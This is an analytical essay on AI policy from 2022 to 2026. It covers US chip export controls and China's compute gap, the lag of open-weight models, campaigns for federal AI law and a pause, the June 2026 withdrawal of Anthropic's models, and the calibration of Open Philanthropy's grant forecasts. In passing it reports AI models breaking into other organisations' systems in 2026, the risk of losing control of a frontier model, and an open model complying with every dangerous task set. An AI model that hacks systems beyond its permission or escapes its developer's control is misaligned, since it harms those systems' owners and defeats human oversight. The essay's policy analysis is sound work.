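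The controls probably sped up Chinese chipmaking somewhat. By Huang's account in Macao News (2025), Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from almost 95% to 50%, and Huawei gained many of the customers Nvidia lost. But Huawei had announced its plan for an all-Chinese supply chain before October 2022, and China was already hoarding equipment, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The policy could have helped Huawei, as Huang says, and still left China with less computing power, as Allen says.

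### Computing capacity

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity for Epoch AI using satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which chips the site held from the opening date of each building and Huawei's sales a few months earlier. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, that interval puts Horinger's capacity at 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's.

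The comparison is between single sites, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may slightly exceed Horinger. But the gap is probably not closing quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each of those chips has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now.

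China seems to lack chips more than data centres to put them in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of less than two and a half to one. The gap in chip production is much larger, which suggests that the controls, rather than a shortage of buildings or electricity, limit China.

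Two other sources of computing power are harder to measure. The first is smuggling, which Allen had warned about in 2022. He pointed out that the rules did not cover Chinese-owned companies operating in other countries, which could buy more chips than they needed and ship the surplus home. He also warned that Congress had provided little extra money for enforcement. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip matched an H100, the median would equal almost twice Horinger's capacity.

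Amodei had argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme that, according to the commentary site Agent Phenomenology, sent $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers through shell companies in Taiwan. At roughly $40,000 for a current Nvidia chip, that is at most about 60,000 chips. This would be a serious breach, but a small one compared with the millions of chips Amodei wanted to keep out of China.

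Chinese companies' second source of computing power is renting, which is legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that they can use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips remotely through cloud providers, with no cap per customer, and that the providers don't publish how much they rent out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it makes providers identify their customers. Estimates based on chips in China may therefore understate what Chinese developers can use, perhaps by a lot.

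### Models only months apart

The gap between American and Chinese models is far smaller than the gap in chips. Researchers usually measure it with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are mostly Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A chip shortage can hardly explain Amazon's lag, so an open model's lag is only a rough measure of the controls' effect.

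Most other estimates are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general ability and for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open models' lag |
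|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

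The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that Raschka's estimate of three months understates the open models' lag. Raschka notes that American companies may also have better models that they have not released. But some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, and these comparisons leave those models out. A lag of four to eight months for China as a whole seems a reasonable guess.

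RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) came closest to predicting this combination. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of 2025 while the United States kept a large lead in total computing capacity. The United States did keep that lead, but Chinese models were still slightly behind American ones at the end of the year.

### How a large gap in chips can leave a small gap in models

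The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly, which helps developers who are behind. Amodei guessed that it falls by a factor of about four each year. A developer a year behind would then need only a quarter of the computing power the leader used to reach the same level.

This only partly explains why the lag is so short. If a Chinese company trained its models with 1/25 of the computing power of its American rivals, which is roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, it would need about 2.3 years to match them, because a factor of 4 per year compounds to about 25 in that time. To stay only three months behind, it would need about 70% of their computing power. Chinese companies must therefore be using much more computing power for their best models than the gap in production implies, or getting help that doesn't appear in a count of chips.

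Both are likely. Production figures leave out the chips China already had. According to reports in January 2025, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Amodei guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. A Chinese company can also use most of its chips to train one model, while its American rivals use many of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. Companies that are behind can also learn from published research and train their models on the answers of a rival's model (distillation).

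The shortage may therefore affect China mainly in ways that benchmarks don't show. Benchmarks measure how good the best model is, but computing capacity also determines how many people can use it, how many agents can run at once and how many experiments researchers can try. If AI systems come to do most AI research, capacity could matter much more than it has so far.

Opponents of the controls argue that the small gap between American and Chinese models means the controls have failed. In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). Advocates reply that DeepSeek got its results with American chips, many of them bought legally, and that the full effect of the controls will appear only as companies train on newer and larger clusters. Some Chinese executives seem to agree that the chip shortage hurts, since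 eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that they were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

How much DeepSeek relies on Huawei matters here, because running a finished model is much easier than training a new one. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, it was still unclear in 2026 how close China was to training frontier models entirely on domestic hardware. If a Chinese company does that and stays within a few months of the frontier, advocates will have lost much of their case. If the gap grows to a year or more as old Nvidia chips wear out, Huang's account will look wrong. Advocates could make their position easier to test by predicting how large the gap will be at the end of 2028. Otherwise they can take a small gap as a reason to tighten the controls and a large one as evidence that the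 controls work.

Amodei's own forecast has the same weakness, because it did not specify whether to count chips or H100-equivalents. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, so by a literal count China is already getting millions of chips, but it has far fewer H100-equivalents.

### Rules that kept changing

The controls have changed several times since 2022, so any single verdict on them is doubtful. After the government banned the H800, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. In 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result (Fortune, 2025). Weeks later the administration moved to revoke a Biden-era rule that limited how many chips other countries could buy. By June Nvidia had dropped China from its sales forecasts (Fortune, 2025).

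| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful chips, design software and equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban on the H800 | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | End of the limits on sales to other countries | Looser, through third countries |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 again | Looser |
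| December 2025 | Announcement that approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 | Looser |

The government has also used the same legal powers for a quite different purpose, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

Developers of a Chinese model released in late 2026 could have used H800s from 2023, H20s from 2024, smuggled H100s, rented Blackwells and Huawei's own chips. The model's score would then reflect several sets of export rules at once, as well as the delay between buying a chip and finishing a model. If the result is disappointing, advocates can blame loopholes and policy reversals while opponents blame the controls themselves, and the timing rarely rules out either explanation.

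### What would have happened without the controls

The lag of Chinese models doesn't measure how much the controls delayed them, because without the controls China might have been six months behind, or it might have been ahead. To estimate the delay, a researcher would need to know how many American chips China would have bought, how many fewer chips Huawei would have made, and how much the extra computing power would have improved Chinese models. The researcher would also have to allow for smuggling and renting, which would have been less attractive if Chinese companies could buy chips legally.

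If Huang's $50 billion is a year's sales and a current Nvidia chip costs about $40,000, China could have bought roughly 1.25 million of them. Each has about the processing power of 2.5 H100s, which makes about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or three and a half times Huawei's output in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those sales would be close to the 3.1 million H100-equivalents above.

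Both calculations probably overstate how much computing capacity the controls cut off. Nvidia's supply is limited, so some sales to China would have come at the expense of American customers, and China has made up part of the loss by renting and smuggling chips. Even if the true loss were only half as large, it would exceed everything Huawei makes. The claim that the controls reduced China's computing capacity is therefore well supported. But neither calculation measures how much this affected the quality of China's models, and the evidence for a large effect on quality is weak.

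### Safety or national advantage

Officials presented the controls as a national security measure. Three weeks before the announcement, Sullivan (2022), then the national security adviser, listed "protecting our technology advantages" among the administration's priorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) emphasised chips "used in military applications". Amodei similarly described the controls' purpose as keeping democracies ahead and preventing China from gaining military dominance, though he wanted China to share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

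The controls have been a partial success in preserving national advantage. The United States has kept a very large lead in computing capacity and a small lead in models. Whether the controls have improved safety depends on which danger is considered.

If the danger is that someone uses a downloaded model to build a weapon or attack computer systems, the length of the lag matters a great deal, because it is the time defenders have to prepare after a capability first appears in a closed model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, was only a few months behind American models on hacking and biology. It refused none of the dangerous tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the controls lengthened the lag from three months to six, they gave defenders useful time but did not stop the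 model from becoming available to everyone.

Export controls on China do little directly to stop a developer from losing control of its most capable model. The companies closest to such a loss of control are American, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 belonged to American developers. The controls could still help indirectly, because a company with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. Alexander defended this as a fallback, with careful companies using their lead for alignment research. A lead of three to eight months allows some of that. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would have used up about a sixth of the gap that Raschka measured.

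The indirect effect could also be the opposite. When officials justify the controls by the need to stay ahead of China, they make it harder to argue for slowing down at home. They also give Chinese leaders a reason to distrust any limit that would preserve the American lead, similar to the reason Soviet leaders had to distrust the Baruch Plan. But a country that controls the chip supply has something to offer in a negotiation, and a treaty to limit AI would probably need to track chips anyway. That leverage weakens as China learns to manage without American chips, which the forum commenter feared in 2022, but based on Epoch's figures, the United States should keep much of it until at least 2030.

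## The campaign for US federal law and for a pause

The export controls restricted Chinese developers, but federal law imposed almost no binding safety duties on American ones. Campaigns since early 2023 for such duties, or for a halt to development, had won little that lasted. In June 2026, an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone forced one of them to withdraw two models.

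### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer paused in response, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

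Musk later wrote that he had known the call would be futile and had wanted his view on record. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that September that the letter had had more impact than he expected, and pointed to Senate hearings and a planned British summit on AI safety. Both men spoke after the outcome was clear, so their remarks can't be scored as forecasts. The letter did well if its aim was to start a debate, but its demand for a pause had very little chance of being met, because every leading company would have had to agree within weeks, with no way to check that its rivals had stopped.

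### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies in the order, both small. Most of the other provisions were instructions to federal agencies.

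Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, provided a recent base rate for how well agencies follow such instructions. They examined two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020, which dealt mainly with AI research and the government's own use of AI. They listed all 45 actions the three documents required and searched public records in late 2022 for evidence that agencies had carried them out. They could verify fewer than 40%, though the true rate was probably higher because agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so, and roughly half had not published the required inventory of their AI systems. Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a lack of staff, expertise and committed leadership.

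Agencies seem to have done better with Biden's order, at least at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Agencies Implementing Management Requirements*, agencies had fully carried out all those due by March 2024. These were among the easier ones, such as setting up councils and writing recruitment plans. Harder work needed money, and Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) quoted critics who said Congress had neglected NIST, the standards agency responsible for much of that work.

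The order failed because Donald Trump, who had campaigned on a promise to repeal it, did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its supporters could have seen this risk when Biden signed it. If a Republican had an even chance of winning in 2024 and an 80% chance of then revoking the order, the order had a 40% chance of being revoked within 15 months.

An older requirement, the duty to list the government's AI systems, proved more durable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces this duty from December 2020 to the present. Congress has since written it into law. A 2024 memorandum under Biden also required agencies to tell people when they used AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both protections.

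### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy concentrated on Congress because presidents can cancel their predecessors' orders. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. In April 2024 it published a model law that would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a federal office that could block their release. The model law also included emergency powers, stricter liability and monitoring of large data centres.

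In less than two years, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, reported that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. He attributed this to an unusually unproductive Congress. The Center did not ask for a pause, because in its experience staffers responded to that idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting.

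In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center would have to close within weeks unless it found new donors. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000. Eight funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. He had sized his team based on donations in 2024, and the refusals surprised him. The Center had therefore misjudged its own allies, whose decisions should have been easier to predict than those of Congress.

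The Center did close. Its staff argued that funders set too high a bar for advocacy and preferred research, which they understood better and considered less risky. One employee estimated, with 90% confidence, that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. The employee also conceded that the Center had hired too quickly and lacked a clear direction, and came to believe these mistakes mattered more than they first seemed to.

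Readers offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, suspected that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors had made funding federal advocacy riskier. Another thought that funders with ties to AI companies might avoid groups that could slow those companies down. This reader was not confident, and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, had supported the Center. A third assumed that funders knew of problems outsiders couldn't see. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* shows that the staff's case persuaded at least one donor to look for other advocacy groups to support.

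The Center closed for lack of money, but that probably isn't why its bill failed to pass. Any particular bill has a few per cent chance at best, and better-funded groups didn't get a comprehensive federal AI law through Congress either. Green-Lowe seems to have understood the odds, since he told readers that the Center would most likely fail but that a small chance of success was worth pursuing given the stakes. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, had been less realistic at the start. By Green-Lowe's account, he left in 2024 partly because political change was harder than he had expected.

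### Why the methods of 2023 stopped working

Green-Lowe thought the movement had wasted its opportunity in 2023 because it had neither a concrete bill nor lobbyists to promote one. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, thought it had attempted too much. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that advocates had pressed for binding rules on dangers that did not yet exist. Such rules are easy to oppose because they impose immediate burdens and have no visible benefits. People who warned about AI-designed pathogens had also lost credibility because their warnings left some officials expecting the danger sooner than the evidence justified.

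He also blamed the movement's alliances, which he thought made it easier for critics to portray AI safety as ordinary hostility to technology. In Europe the movement had joined a broad coalition to save the AI Act, and in California it had accepted support for SB 1047 from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Green-Lowe, by contrast, credited Hollywood actors with part of the bill's progress. Neither of them could show what would have happened without these allies, though the bill did pass both chambers.

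In a later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht explained why expert briefings had become less effective. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed help, so experts could argue for caution while teaching them. By 2025 many politicians thought they understood the subject, and could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but rarely ranked them as a priority. AI safety was associated closely enough with Democrats to attract Republican retaliation, yet Democrats did little to defend it. Its proposals were also too costly to pass quietly with votes from both parties.

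Leicht recommended building government institutions such as the AI safety institutes and saving political capital for later. He warned against "poisoned wins", including state laws that opponents could hold against the movement. This advice now looks doubtful, because SB 53 passed within a year of SB 1047's veto and other states copied it, while the federal government enacted nothing comparable. He had expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective the next time. They weakened SB 53 but did not stop it.

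### Preemption and industry money

The clearest sign of a backlash was the effort to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* describes that order as a forerunner of the one he signed in June 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Gaikwad and colleagues report that Congress had not enacted preemption by late 2026.

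Preemption has a poor record for a policy with the president's support. In the 98-issue lobbying study, changes that the administration wanted succeeded more often than not. But the same status quo bias that usually defeats advocates of new AI rules also worked against preemption.

In August 2025, ahead of the 2026 elections, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. It wanted a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group.

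Election results are a weak measure of what such money achieves. A committee can win most of its races by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, and the swing to the Democrats in 2026 obscures the effect of either side's money. Policy is a better measure, and the industry had not yet secured preemption.

### Whether advocacy caused the opposition

There is some evidence that it did. The fight over SB 1047 brought together investors, open-source developers and academics who, as Leicht pointed out, would not need to find each other again. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the assembly member who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. If advocates had not pushed for frontier safety bills, the group would have had a less obvious opponent.

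But the industry had many other reasons to organise. The number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to Gaikwad and colleagues, and only a few concerned catastrophic risk. The 2025 moratorium would have covered laws on deepfakes and hiring as well as frontier models. Employers had lobbied to narrow New York City's hiring law before the AI safety movement had much influence. Leading the Future also followed the example of Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry used to great effect in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

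Advocacy therefore probably influenced when the opposition organised and whom it attacked, but a wealthy industry facing more than a hundred state laws would very likely have organised anyway. If so, a more cautious movement would have achieved less and still faced nearly as much opposition.

### The federal intervention of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The administration began to consider reviewing frontier models before release. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* quotes one commentator who thought it "great to see the White House leading on this" and another who called the idea a giant step backwards for innovation.

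In late May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an AI executive order after inviting AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. It offered developers a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), still rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and disclaimed any power to require licences.

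Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, that Tuesday. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users might be able to get around its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and the administration had asked for its opinion. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (Cai and Haslett 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). On Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and the company took both offline.

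Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The order had not specified the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Edward Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

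Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. After what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to treat such a request as an order. OpenAI got approval for a wider launch on 8 July. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says the secrecy leaves it unclear which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did.

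Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models. The request to OpenAI suggests that security concerns were at least part of the reason, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government. But officials could abuse a power that they can use without published criteria. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government able to block a developer's revenue could demand almost anything, including limits on speech.

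### A proposed ban and proposed limits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is far more drastic than the 2023 letter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that some existing models already have them. The bill has not passed, and its chance of becoming law in anything like its present form before 2029 is probably no more than 1% or 2%, because a president who opposes heavy regulation could veto it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that improves itself, which is more likely to pass.

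On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

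Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future 15 months earlier. He could oppose state laws and still support limits that companies negotiate among themselves, so his proposal isn't necessarily a change of mind. It is also only a proposal, with the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. Even so, the leading companies ignored a request for a six-month pause in 2023, and by late 2026 the heads of one of them were suggesting conditions under which they would stop.

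### Who predicted the change

Several people had expected an incident to revive political interest. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advised advocates to prepare policies for such a moment, which might follow "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure". Both came in 2026. Specialists made other predictions in the weeks around the June order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued as soon as Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme was really compulsory. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy site, predicted on 8 June that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis.

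| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht, December 2024 | Biden's order was in peril | Trump revoked it seven weeks later |
| A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal, May 2025 | The federal government would very likely try to override new state AI laws | It tried, but Congress did not agree |
| Green-Lowe, May 2025 | A disaster or "warning shot" could move Congress to act | The warnings came, but the president acted and Congress did not |
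| Green-Lowe, May 2025 | Without emergency powers set out in law, the government might respond too weakly or overreact | Officials improvised with export controls |
| Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026 | The voluntary programme would work as compulsory licensing | Largely right within a month |
| Just Security, June 2026 | Courts would block permits that lacked a legal basis | Untested: officials relied on export law and informal requests |

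None of these forecasts included a percentage, and most had no deadline. Green-Lowe's point about emergency powers was the most perceptive, because critics on both left and right complained about the same problem a year later. But nobody in the table predicted in 2024 or 2025 that the Trump administration would intervene. Even in June 2026, a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order surprising and a win for the "safety contingent" inside the administration.

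Pessimists who concluded from the setbacks of 2025 that the federal government would not restrain an American developer were also proved wrong, within about 18 months. A few months before the government intervened, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the regulation on which responsible scaling policies depended was extremely unlikely. He may still be right about predictable rules tied to capability tests.

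### Who caused it

The most direct cause was a model that could hack. An administration focused on national security would probably have reacted to it even if the AI safety movement had never existed, but advocates helped supply the method. In 2023, companies had promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. The government set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, and the institute arranged to examine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 but kept it, which supports Leicht's view that institutions survive more easily than rules.

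Anthropic gained more influence than any other safety advocate by building a dangerous model and announcing what it could do. Its defenders had long argued that a company at the frontier of AI could warn governments credibly. The government believed Anthropic's warning, then used it as a reason to take the company's models offline.

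## How accurate funders' predictions about their own grants have been

Few advocates of AI rules have attached probabilities to their expectations, but the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has made thousands of numerical forecasts about its grants. It began recording them in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Its 2022 review of those forecasts is probably the best evidence of how well calibrated anyone in the movement is about their own work. The forecasts cover grants in many fields, including farm animal welfare and global health as well as AI.

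An Open Philanthropy employee who recommends a grant writes an internal write-up making the case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Write-ups usually contain three to eight predictions, which go into a database if the grant is approved. The same employee normally marks each one true or false later, often while deciding whether to renew the grant. A dashboard then shows employees how often the predicted events happened at each level of confidence.

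By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 true or false. Prieto, who wrote the review, published the counts behind this table.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
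| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Events happened about as often as staff expected over most of the range, except in the last row, which covers predictions above 90%. Three of the eight events in that row did not happen. Predictions of exactly 90% are in the row above, where staff did well. A well-calibrated forecaster who said 95% eight times would see at least three failures less than 1% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. But the eight predictions could come from a handful of people or grants.

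### Good calibration, weak resolution

The overall Brier score was 0.217. As Prieto (2022) showed in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides for a forecasting workshop, it breaks down like this:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (outcome uncertainty)

Miscalibration barely hurt the staff's score, and correcting all of it would have improved the score only to 0.213. Their probabilities roughly matched how often the predicted events happened, but they were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Resolution, which measures that ability, could have been as high as 0.25, but theirs was 0.037. Sorting the events into two equal piles, one in which 69% happened and one in which 31% did, would give the same resolution.

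Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Lack of research seems a likely explanation, but the sample may also have made good resolution harder. Open Philanthropy records predictions only for grants it approves, so staff had already rejected the proposals they thought weakest, and the rest may have been hard to tell apart. Because there are no predictions for rejected proposals, the review also can't show whether Open Philanthropy was right to turn down groups such as the Center for AI Policy.

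Open Philanthropy's score was not unusually bad. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, although they answered different questions and could update their answers. But Open Philanthropy's staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time, even though improving their accuracy was one reason they made forecasts.

### Marking their own work

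Staff usually chose the events, set the probabilities and judged the outcomes. One reason is that the employee who handles a grant is often the only person who knows what the grantee did. But this arrangement lets staff pick easy events or give themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Prieto told the workshop that he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

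Slightly generous scoring by staff would be enough to change the result. Suppose they had given 40 events an 80% chance and marked them true, but a stricter judge would have marked them false. The stricter marking would raise the squared error on each from 0.04 to 0.64 and the overall score from 0.217 to about 0.249, roughly the score from saying 50% every time. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would take only about 5% of the predictions scored.

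Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because they belonged to active grants that might be renewed. If those averaged 0.30, the combined score would again be about 0.25. Their actual effect is hard to guess, because grants being considered for renewal may be going better than average, but staff may have expected that. Staff gave up on scoring 115 more because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long.

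Having outsiders write the questions and score the predictions would reduce the bias, but Prieto saw several obstacles. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would need a lot of background to write good questions, and scorers who demanded too much of grantees might annoy them.

### Milestones and effects

Most of Prieto's examples concern a grantee's progress or somebody's opinion of it:

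- a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018
- a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years
- an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant

The last of these is partly a prediction about the forecaster's own decision. One example that comes closer to a real-world effect is the prediction that a grantee would play a lead role in winning more than 20 new commitments from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. But someone still has to judge how much the grantee contributed, and the commitments would help hens only if companies kept them.

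For an AI policy grant, a comparable milestone might be that a think tank hires three researchers and publishes a model bill. Both steps come before the first of the five stages between a proposal and a safer world. A funder could predict such milestones very well without being able to predict whether legislators would adopt the bill or whether it would reduce risk. Feedback becomes scarcer at each stage, so there is little reason to expect people to be as well calibrated about the later ones.

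The forecasts were also mostly short-term. About half looked two years ahead or less, and only 13% looked four or more years ahead. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but staff chose the questions and may have made long-range forecasts only when the outcome seemed fairly predictable. The result therefore doesn't show that they could predict a law's effect ten years ahead.

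Some staff did not find the exercise valuable, partly because the predictions had little connection to decisions. Prieto suggested that staff might spend less time forecasting individual grants and more time forecasting broad questions of strategy. For AI, one might be whether any US state will require independent audits of frontier models by 2028. Forecasts like that would test the movement's judgement about interventions much better than predictions about individual grants do.

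### No score for AI grants and no second review

The review doesn't give the accuracy of forecasts about AI grants. It reports only that 75% of focus areas with at least $10 million in grants scored below 0.25, which is better than chance. The AI team could have scored best of all or done no better than chance. Open Philanthropy should know the team's score, since it had dashboards for teams as well as individuals.

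Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published another review of its predictions since 2022. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced a dedicated forecasting team that would occasionally publish insights from the internal process, and cited the 2022 review as an example. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting grants in March 2026, though its grantmakers still make probabilistic predictions.

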